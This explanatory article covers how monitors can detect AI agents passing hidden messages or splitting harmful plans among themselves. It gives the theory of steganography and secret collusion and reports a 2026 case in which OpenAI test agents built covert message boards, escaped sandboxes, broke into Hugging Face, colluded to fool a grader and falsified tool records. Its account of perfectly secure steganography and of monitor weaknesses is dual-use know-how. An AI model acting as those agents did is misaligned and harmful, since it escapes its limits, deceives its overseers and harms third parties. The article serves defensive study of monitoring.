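# Monitoring groups of AI agents for hidden messages and for harmful plans split among them

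## What are hidden channels and divided plans, and why does watching each agent miss them?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and sending messages. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as a model run in a loop. At each step, the model reads the record of everything that has happened so far and writes either text or a tool call, such as a command to search the web or send an email. The software around the model then adds the result to that record. An agent's transcript is the record of its messages, tool calls and, where available, written reasoning. A monitor is a person, a program or another model that examines agents' activity and raises an alarm.

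Agents increasingly work in groups. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact by messaging each other directly or by changing a shared environment. The definition therefore includes two agents that never message each other but edit the same spreadsheet. It also includes two strangers' shopping agents that meet on a marketplace, even if no one planned the meeting.

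Many monitors judge one transcript, or one step of it, at a time. Such a local monitor is adequate only if a group of well-behaved agents is itself well behaved, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that individually safe agents can make up an unsafe system. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, likewise warn that groups could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that nobody could ascribe to any one member. A local monitor can miss the danger because the agents exchange information that it does not see or cannot recognise, or because somebody has split a harmful task into pieces too small to look suspicious.

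### The prisoners' problem

In 1984 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed a puzzle that *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) calls the canonical thought experiment for covert communication. Two accomplices have been arrested and are about to go to cells far apart. They can communicate only by letters, carried by couriers who work for the warden. The warden suspects that they want to plan an escape, but he lets them write on condition that he can read everything, because he hopes to trick one of them with a forged or altered letter. The prisoners accept because they cannot plan without letters. They must hide the plan in letters that look innocent to the warden, and they also need a way to tell a real letter from a forgery. Simmons called the hidden means of communication within the open letters a subliminal channel.

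Most of the prisoners' puzzle also applies to AI agents, with the agents as the prisoners, their messages as the letters and a monitor as the warden. The operator could end the danger by forbidding the agents to communicate, but would then lose the benefit of having a group.

The warden knows who his two prisoners are, an advantage that a monitor of AI agents usually lacks. The monitor may not know which agents are colluding, how many are, or whether any are. A group of *n* agents contains 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible subgroups of two or more, or 11 for four agents, 1,013 for ten and more than a million for twenty.

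The prisoners have a difficulty too, because both must use the same code. Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) note in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* that sender and receiver have to settle on one without discussing it openly. They may both know the code from the start. If not, each may pick the option that stands out most, much as two people who lose each other in a strange city might both head for the main station.

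### Covert channels, steganography and distributed plans

Writers on this subject use "hidden", "covert" and "secret" loosely. For instance, *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes covert messages on monitored channels, where the channel is visible and only the message is hidden. It helps to distinguish three things, because each needs a different kind of monitoring.

A **covert channel** is a route for passing information that the operator did not intend or does not watch. For example, a pupil sitting an exam might tape a note inside a toilet cubicle for a friend to find. The note can be in plain English because no invigilator looks there. Agents might similarly use a shared folder that nobody logs. In the 2026 incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents built a covert channel for themselves. Once the operator finds the channel,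 the messages may be easy to read.

**Steganography** is hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that nobody else notices it. For example, a teenager and a younger sister might agree that any mention of the neighbour's cat in a postcard home means "the party is on". Their parents could read the whole postcard first without noticing the message. If the teenager encrypted the postcard instead, the parents would see gibberish and know at once that the children were hiding something. Motwani and colleagues set two requirements for steganography. Someone who reads the whole channel must not be able to detect the transmission, and the receiver's reconstruction of the message must carry some information about the original (*I*(*m*; *m̂*) > 0, where *m* is the message and *m̂* the reconstruction). The second requirement is trivial to meet on its own. The first is hard, though researchers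 have proved that under certain conditions it can be met against any reader of the text.

A **distributed harmful plan** is a harmful task divided among agents, sessions or accounts so that the harm shows only when someone joins the parts. A burglar sends one acquaintance to ask when a family goes on holiday, another to hire a van, and a third to ask a locksmith about a certain make of lock. These are all ordinary errands. The acquaintances need not exchange secret messages, and they need not know what the errands are for. Pramod and colleagues write the same idea down for a user who splits a harmful aim *h* into requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ:

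- taken together, the requests accomplish *h*;
- no single request *q*ᵢ accomplishes *h*.

Under this definition, a local monitor can classify every request correctly and still miss the plan, because no fragment (one agent's or session's part) is harmful by itself. A more capable local monitor may detect faint clues that a careless attacker leaves, but it cannot find evidence in transcripts it has no access to.

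Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters on difficult cybersecurity exercises in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor caught essentially all attacks that stayed inside one conversation, while flagging about 5% of innocent sessions. When they spread the attack over separate accounts, the monitor caught about 20%. The monitor was a small model from 2025, so the exact figures will become outdated, but the monitor and its instructions were the same in both tests, and only the layout of the attack changed.

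The three problems can occur together. For example, agents might divide a harmful plan among themselves and use steganography to coordinate it. The problems can also occur separately, and then the remedy for one does nothing about another. Rewording every message might destroy a hidden code, but the burglar's three errands would still look as harmless as before.

### Secret collusion

Motwani and colleagues introduced the term secret collusion for AI agents. They define collusion as coordinating in ways that depart from the rules the system's designer intended. The collusion is secret when the agents use steganography to make their hidden channels look innocuous. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, use the term more widely, for any agents that pursue a result their operator has not sanctioned and hide their cooperation from their overseers. This wider sense includes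 agents that plot in plain language over an unmonitored channel. It still excludes the burglar's errand-runners, who have no unapproved aim of their own.

Motwani and colleagues argue that incentives can lead agents to collude secretly even if nobody told them to. Suppose an agent's score is the sum of how well it reaches its main goal and how well it respects side conditions, such as a rule against fraud. Suppose also that collusion helps with the main goal, and that the agent loses points only if the overseer notices. Then secret collusion scores higher than both honest work and open collusion. In an invented example, honest work scores 10 points, undetected collusion scores 15, and open collusion scores 7 because the agent loses 8 points for being caught. The argument requires only a training process that favours higher scores, not an intention to deceive.

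The argument assumes that secret collusion is never caught. If a monitor catches a share *p* of it, the average return falls to 15 − 8*p*, which is above 10 as long as *p* is below 0.625. With these numbers, collusion would still be worth attempting if the monitor caught half of it. A heavier penalty would lower this threshold, so the result depends on the operator's response as well as on the monitor. How often real training produces such incentives is a separate empirical question.

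### What a monitor can see

The warden had letters and nothing else. Monitors of AI agents may have more than that, depending on who runs them.

The simplest monitor reads the messages that agents send each other. Motwani and colleagues distinguish a passive monitor, which only observes, from an active one, which can also insert messages or alter the agents' internal states. Simmons's warden, who could forge messages, was an active monitor. A monitor may also see the agents' actions, such as tool calls, payments, votes or file changes. These matter because an agent can write one thing and do another.

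Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning is often the most useful text for a monitor to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. The evaluations tested individual models, not colluding groups, and OpenAI warns that the advantage may be fragile if training methods change.

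Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads and writes. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, may detect something that the agent never puts into words. Mohsin and Rahman give their monitor each agent's public messages and the activations behind them, but not the agents' instructions or their private channel. Reading activations requires control over the machines that run the model, which a business that rents a closed model over the internet normally does not have. Even with that access, a probe cannot find a harmful purpose in an agent that does not know what its fragment of a distributed plan is for.

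Finally, a monitor may have access to many accounts or sessions at once, like the one Brown and colleagues designed. Usually only the company that provides the model can run such a monitor, and even that company cannot see the fragments an attacker sends to a competitor's model. A cross-agent monitor must also weigh evidence from several transcripts together. A program that judges each transcript by itself is still a local monitor, even if it reads a million of them.

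### How to score a monitor

A monitor typically gives each case a suspicion score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold the operator picks. Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor catches. The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both numbers and never reduces either, so we learn very little about a monitor from one number alone.

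Here is an invented example with ten groups of agents, five of them colluding, ranked by score.

| Group | What the group was doing | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Colluding | 0.97 |
| B | Honest | 0.93 |
| C | Colluding | 0.88 |
| D | Colluding | 0.84 |
| E | Colluding | 0.79 |
| F | Colluding | 0.71 |
| G | Honest | 0.40 |
| H | Honest | 0.33 |
| I | Honest | 0.21 |
| J | Honest | 0.12 |

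With the threshold at 0.75, the monitor flags groups A to E, which are four of the five colluding groups (80% recall) and one of the five honest groups (a 20% false-alarm rate).

To measure a monitor's performance without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use AUROC, the chance that the monitor scores a random real case above a random innocent one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. Pairing each of the table's five colluding groups with each of its five honest groups gives 25 pairs. Group A outscores all five honest groups, and C, D, E and F outscore four each, so the monitor ranks 21 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.84.

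Now suppose the operator can tolerate no false alarms. The threshold has to go above 0.93 to avoid flagging group B, so the monitor catches only group A. Recall is 20%, even though the monitor's scores and AUROC haven't changed. One very suspicious-looking honest group barely lowers AUROC, which averages over all pairs, but it makes the monitor miss most of the groups it should catch when the threshold is strict.

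For this reason Mohsin and Rahman first choose a limit, mainly 1%, on the share of innocent cases that may raise an alarm. They set the threshold to stay within that limit and report recall there. Rose and colleagues make a similar point about their own detectors. On a varied set of collusion tasks unlike those in training, their best method caught 38% of colluding runs at a 1% false-alarm limit. That figure is rough because the set had only 36 honest runs, so even one false alarm would have exceeded the limit.

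The false-alarm rate has to be low because collusion is presumably rare. If 100 out of a million groups of agents collude, a monitor with 80% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate produces 80 real alarms and about 200,000 false ones. At a 1% rate, the false alarms drop to about 10,000, or around 125 for every real one, and at 0.1% they drop to about 1,000. A person or another model has to review all of these alarms.

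Published studies also differ in how many false alarms they allow and in what they count. Pramod and colleagues allow false alarms on up to 10% of innocent transcripts, while Mohsin and Rahman's main limit is 1%. Mohsin and Rahman count whole group discussions. Brown and colleagues treat a distributed attack as caught once the monitor blocks any one of its harmful requests, and they count false alarms by innocent conversation.

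## Has this happened outside experiments, and what did the monitors see?

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on practice targets, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. The agents organised the break-in on a message board they had set up inside OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's staff had come across an earlier version of that board two weeks before.

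Few real cases of covert coordination come with this much evidence. OpenAI published a technical report with a detailed timeline. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

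### How the break-in escaped notice

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to exploit that flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and meant the agents to have no contact with each other. But they could all fetch software packages from one shared store using the same login, so one agent could leave something there and another could find it.

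An agent left the first message on 12 May, during a training run. It needed a file that it could not reach, so it wrote: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such messages and write their own. They did this with the login that OpenAI had given them, without hacking anything.

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving each other notes in the shared store | No alert reported |
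| 26 May | Reached the internet, partly with tips from the notes | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the internal network; staff found the board but let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the store offline |
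| 8 July | Started a new board on the rebuilt store | No alert reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No alert reported |
| 19–20 July | Extended their access inside OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July; responders linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest chance to prevent what followed. Responders traced the network scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not explain why, but signs of hacking may have seemed normal to the staff because the run was a hacking test.

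After the outage of 4 and 5 July, OpenAI treated the problem as a security flaw in the store. It rebuilt the store, fixed the flaw that the agents had used, withdrew the shared login and resumed the tests on 7 July. On-call staff had identified the message board eight days earlier, but the incident response leaders either did not know it existed or did not understand its significance. The rebuild erased the old messages but not what the agents had learned, and the research model that later did most of the damage had been in training while the first board was open. By the evening of 8 July, its agents had found a new place in the store to write to each other.

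The alert of 19 July concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hugging Face had discovered that attack itself and announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted the company the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face recognised two of the logins as ones it had already replaced after the break-in, and it had seen the same outside account in its own investigation. Identifying the attacker required records from both companies.

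### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. The rest ran on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards against hacking.

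Most of the trouble began with impossible tasks. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 22% made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without attacking anything. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI's grading did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check their transcripts for cheating. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool this grader, which did not exist. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a search for clues about how this imagined grader worked.

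The agents divided the labour among themselves. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, around 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results might help the other agents. When the attack started, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours. More than 90% of them soon joined the attack, although they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

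This bears on the argument of Motwani and colleagues that training can reward agents for colluding even if nobody intends it. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that agents had occasionally improvised channels to share information, and that training had then reinforced the habit. During the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing on data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply. The agents' secrecy was narrower than in the theory, though, because they were trying to deceive the automated grader, and both investigations found little or no sign that they were trying to deceive people.

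### How investigators reconstructed the traffic

OpenAI had already located the board when the outside investigators arrived, and much of the remaining work was searching and matching. OpenAI gave them data from the part of the store that held the main board, which contained about 20 million entries. The agents had begun their messages with "zz", probably because the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put the messages at the top. About 1.2 million entries started that way. Most were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Wijk and colleagues reassembled these into about 6,000 files. They also found about 63,000 other messages, and they could not sort the rest.

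To find out who had written the messages, OpenAI searched its test transcripts for the board's address followed by "zz". The search returned 1,196 transcripts, and an earlier batch brought the total to about 1,300. The transcripts recorded when each agent started and stopped but not when it took each action, so the investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times. They then looked for the actions that had produced 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded from the results that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Much of the rest was missing because the agents' sandboxes had sometimes reset and wiped part of the record.

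These figures are good for a channel already discovered, but much less informative about any that remain undiscovered. The agents had used another part of the store for messages five hours before the main board opened, and a few exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the store's unauthorised communication. Wijk and colleagues thought this plausible but did not check it carefully.

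At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool records, in which the transcript shows one command but the computer ran another. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". Still, most monitors depend on transcripts, and these agents had learned to alter theirs within days. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered records in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its monitors read from a different copy.

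### GPT-5.6 Sol as investigator

Many of the transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to teams of agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face. They used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied for free. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

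Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their findings less reliable. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A subtler problem was that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen logins to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent for a second opinion, it replied that the first might have been too harsh, because the attacker had approval from the other agents on the board.

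The investigators also could not rule out that Sol misled them on purpose. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as unwanted, and reading hundreds of transcripts about agents helping each other might have encouraged it to do the same. The investigators caught no lies, but they were not confident that they would have noticed one.

This affects some findings more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents fits the result of a plain text search, which requires no judgement about motives. Claims about why agents acted, or how often they meant to deceive, depend heavily on Sol. The 7% figure is probably too low, because Sol's sweep missed records falsified by the agent that founded the main board. The check that the other 18.8 million entries in the store held no messages also relied partly on a sample Sol picked. Using a model from another developer would at least have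 avoided having Sol investigate agents from its own developer. It would also help to plant transcripts with known misbehaviour among the real ones and count how many the investigating model reports.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry in other ways. It set a review period that ended on 13 July, before the intrusion into its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the report. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who points out that groups like METR need OpenAI's goodwill to keep their access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some decisions about the text, but they stand by their conclusions.

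### Would a better monitor have caught it?

Anyone who read the agents' messages could have understood what was happening without breaking a code. The notes from May were in plain English. By July the agents were writing in strings of capitals and technical shorthand, which the investigators found hard to follow without context, but requests for help were still recognisable. An agent that discovered the new board described it in its reasoning as "a covert mailbox among agents".

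The failure came before the point where a better method for decoding hidden messages could have helped. OpenAI did not watch the store as a place where agents might talk, and the people who noticed the board did not stop the run or get word to those who could have judged the board's importance.

OpenAI's tests support this reading. In Codex, its coding product, a second model can review any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. OpenAI ran this reviewer on recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI also estimates that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Neither the reviewer nor the monitor was running on the ExploitGym agents in July, and OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking to measure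 the models' full ability.

The Codex reviewer is a local monitor, but it did well here because the plan was not well disguised. Using a stolen login is harmful whatever the other 700 agents are doing, so a monitor can detect it from one agent's transcript. A plan split into steps that each look harmless would be much harder for a local monitor to detect.

OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It ran them on recordings it already knew to be bad, and it reports no false-alarm rate. False alarms could be frequent, because almost every innocent run in a hacking test contains some hacking. An alarm also achieves nothing if the person who receives it decides to carry on, as happened on 27 June.

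### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has since changed its rules for responding to alarms. Its monitors are now meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and the most serious alarms page someone at any hour. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also drawing up a list of signals that staff must escalate, which includes unauthorised coordination between agents.

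OpenAI also announced more monitoring of models' written reasoning in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). The new system adds about a fifth to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By October it had five layers, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026): probes on the model's activations, a model that reviews what the agent does, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally people. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the probes check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it produces.

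OpenAI gives its fullest account of the new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now monitors everything its most advanced research models do and every internal use of a model that has tools. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and output from the most advanced research models also stops if that system fails.

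The new monitors have had at least one success. In September they detected a research model that had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI reacted much faster and more firmly than it had in June. Outsiders don't know how much the monitors miss, though OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its monitoring from the inside.

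Isolating agents from each other is still difficult. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that when the company set its own models to attack the rebuilt training environment, they found, among other things, communication across supposedly isolated tasks. Reading the agents' reasoning may also become less useful. Nolan reports that OpenAI's own evaluations found that the written reasoning of Astra, a newer model, reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

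### The public wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which describes a board on the open internet. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were apparently doing a web research test with controlled web access, and discovered that they could edit public wikis. They settled on a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming.

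The agents used the wiki for about two months, starting in May. Nolan reports more than 15,000 edits, and CPO Magazine's *Security Researchers Say OpenAI Agents Took Over a German Message Board* reports about 18,000 posts. The agents exchanged tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors on pages that anyone could read. Roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When the wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

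The first people to act against this channel were the moderators of a hobby website, who could see the messages but, unlike OpenAI, could not see the agents behind them. The researchers noticed that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site, and inferred that OpenAI had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September, and has not said when it learned of it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks.

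There were probably more such boards. Within hours of the first report, volunteers began finding other sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the Hugging Face incident had been improvising message boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues also note a report of similar boards among another company's agents. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over what the state counts as at least 80 escapes from test environments.

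### The espionage campaign of 2025

In an earlier case, people directed the agents. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It described a group of hackers who used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers chose the targets and approved the main decisions, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work.

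The hackers split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. This is much closer to the burglar's errands than the Hugging Face attack is. The OpenAI agents wrote in their reasoning that they were doing something out of bounds, so a monitor could read it there. The hackers had given Claude a false story, so a monitor reading its reasoning in one session might have found only that story.

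Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and spent about ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it identified them. It had to piece the campaign together from separate sessions, which it could do because they all ran on its own service. Anthropic did this after it became suspicious; monitors that link accounts automatically are a newer idea. This information comes only from Anthropic, and it does not show how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

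### Did any of these cases involve steganography?

As far as anyone has reported, none of these cases involved steganography. The agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote their July messages as folder names, which is unusual, but they did not disguise the messages as anything else. They also encoded or encrypted some files, which is not steganography because it does not hide the existence of a message. The wiki posts were public. In the espionage campaign, the hackers lied about the purpose of the tasks and had no need to hide one message inside another.

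This is weak evidence that agents do not use steganography. Investigators found the messages on OpenAI's store by searching for a label that the agents meant to be noticed, and a well-hidden message would have no such label. The agents also had little reason to disguise what they wrote on a board that nobody was reading, but closer monitoring could give them a reason. OpenAI's October description of its monitoring system includes a section on monitoring agents without encouraging them to hide what they do.

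## Can a hidden message be made impossible to detect?

In theory, a hidden message can be made impossible to detect. Researchers have proved that two parties who share a secret key can hide messages in a language model's text so well that no test of the text does better than guessing. But the proof depends on conditions that real agents may not meet, and it covers only the text, so a monitor may still catch the agents in other ways.

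### Cachin's definition

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin restated the warden's task as a problem in statistics. According to Quanta Magazine, he thought about language in terms of probabilities. Someone writing an innocent letter is more likely to use the word "the" than the word "lexicon", and some whole letters are likewise more likely than others. Letters that carry hidden messages may have slightly different probabilities. A warden who can only read the letters has no clue other than such a difference.

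Cachin measured the difference with relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that an innocent sender writes the text *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the probability that a sender with something to hide writes it. The divergence is

*D* = Σ *P*(*x*) ln [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts. *D* is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive if they differ. Its unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. A hiding scheme is ε-secure if *D* is below ε, and perfectly secure if *D* is zero.

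Suppose an agent ends half of its status reports with "Done" and half with "Finished" when it is honest, but 57% with "Done" and 43% with "Finished" when it is hiding messages. Then *D* is 0.5 ln (0.50/0.57) + 0.5 ln (0.50/0.43), or about 0.01 nats. A monitor that flags every "Done" catches 57% of the reports with hidden messages, but it also flags 50% of the reports without them. No other way of judging single reports produces a wider gap between recall and the false-alarm rate.

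Now suppose the agent can hide messages and still keep the split at exactly 50–50. Any test of the text is in effect a list of texts that trigger an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability that an innocent sender writes something on the list, and recall is the probability that a sender with something to hide does. If *D* is zero, these probabilities are equal whatever is on the list. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm limit therefore catches at most 1% of the hidden messages, and its AUROC is 0.5. A more intelligent monitor would do no better, because it would only have a different list. Collecting more messages doesn't help either, as long as the whole sequence has the same probabilities as an innocent one.

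### A proof that covers AI-written text

For years, perfectly secure schemes existed only for special kinds of cover text. For example, Wang and Moulin assumed in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that each symbol was independent of the ones before it, which is not true of the words in a sentence. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues removed this restriction in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022). They proved that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, a way of pairing encrypted messages with cover texts that leaves the overall probabilities of both unchanged.

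Suppose a shopkeeper near a harbour puts a red or blue lamp in his window each evening, choosing the colour by tossing a coin. Later he starts using the red lamp to tell smugglers that the customs officers are away, which happens on a random half of evenings. A neighbour who writes down the colour every evening for a year will notice no change, because red still comes up at random half the time. To discover the signal, the neighbour would also have to know when the customs officers were away.

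Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved that a perfectly secure scheme carries the most information when its coupling has the lowest possible entropy, which roughly means that the pairing leaves as little as possible to chance. Perfect security therefore need not make hidden communication slow. The researchers tested their method on text from the language model GPT-2, synthetic speech and small images. In every case, the divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Three older methods had divergences many orders of magnitude larger and generally carried less information.

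The paper says a 30-second synthetic voicemail can hide up to 225 kilobytes. Its own figures for the audio imply that the unit should be kilobits, but 225 kilobits could still hold several thousand words. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that statistical tests for hidden messages may have little value in the situation Cachin described.

### How evidence adds up when the disguise is imperfect

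If *D* is above zero, a monitor can build up evidence by collecting more messages. The divergences of independent messages add up, so *n* messages have a total divergence of *nD*. If the monitor keeps its false-alarm rate fixed, its chance of missing the sender falls roughly as exp(−*nD*). With *D* = 0.01, that chance is near 5% after about 300 messages and near 1% after about 460.

This asymptotic approximation describes how fast misses become rarer over very long runs. It leaves out factors that matter in shorter runs, including how strict the false-alarm limit is. For the agent that writes "Done" and "Finished", one can calculate the misses more directly. Suppose the monitor counts how often the agent writes "Done" and sets its threshold so that it flags at most 5% of honest agents.

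| Reports collected | Chance of a miss, approximation | Chance of a miss, direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 62% |
| 300 | 5% | 22% |
| 460 | 1% | 10% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 1% |

This monitor needs about 550 reports, rather than 300, to miss only 5% of the agents that hide messages. It would still miss nearly half of them after 300 reports if its false-alarm limit were 1%.

Both columns assume the monitor knows both distributions. An operator can estimate how honest agents write, but the estimate goes out of date when the model or the task changes. If an update makes honest agents write "Done" 57% of the time, they will look exactly like agents hiding messages. The operator is even less likely to know how hidden messages change the text, because that depends on a code nobody has found yet.

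Each report also gives the monitor much less evidence if few reports carry a hidden message. If the agent hides a message in only one report out of ten, the share of reports that end in "Done" rises only from 50% to 50.7%. *D* then falls about a hundredfold, so the monitor needs about a hundred times as many reports.

### Penalties, inspection and rewording

Motwani and colleagues apply these ideas to groups of AI agents. In their formal model, every subgroup of agents has its own channel, and the monitor can read all the channels. A more powerful monitor can also see each agent's internal state and rerun the agent to find out how it would behave.

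Perfect security would make the incentive for secret collusion very hard to remove. In the earlier example with invented scores, honest work earns 10 points, secret collusion earns 15, and being flagged loses 8. A monitor that does no better than guessing flags honest and colluding agents at the same rate, *f*. Honest work then brings 10 − 8*f* points on average, and collusion brings 15 − 8*f*. Collusion stays 5 points ahead whatever the alarm rate, and a heavier penalty doesn't change this because honest agents receive it just as often.

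A monitor that can inspect the agents has better prospects in principle. Motwani and colleagues prove that such a monitor could detect steganography if it had an explicit list of what an agent knows and could check whether the agent's messages rest on innocent facts. However, a model's knowledge is implicit in its parameters, so nobody can simply read off such a list. They are also pessimistic about training models not to hide messages, because if the knowledge that two agents share is large or unknown, there are too many possible codes to train against.

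A monitor that is allowed to alter messages can have another model paraphrase each one before delivery. Motwani and colleagues consider an ideal paraphraser that preserves only a message's meaning. They prove that the amount of hidden information that can survive is at most the semantic entropy, which measures how much freedom the agent has in what it says, not how it says it.

An agent that recommends one of eight equally good restaurants can hide up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits in its choice. Paraphrasing can destroy a code in the wording, but it has to keep the restaurant's name, so it doesn't remove those bits. The monitor could destroy them too by swapping one restaurant for another. That would do no harm here, but in other cases the agent may have a good reason for its choice that the monitor doesn't know about. If only one answer is correct, the agent can't hide a message in its choice of answer,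 and an ideal paraphraser removes any message hidden in the wording.

Limiting the amount of hidden information does not limit the harm that information can do. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) argues that even a tiny channel can be enough to select a damaging outcome. If two agents have already agreed on a plan, one agent needs only a single bit to signal the other to start.

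### What the proofs leave open

The theorem on perfect security assumes that the sender and receiver have already exchanged a secret key over a secure channel. Motwani and colleagues add that the two must also agree on how to encode and decode messages and on the model's text-generation settings. Agents with no prior contact would have to arrange all this first, and a monitor might catch them doing it.

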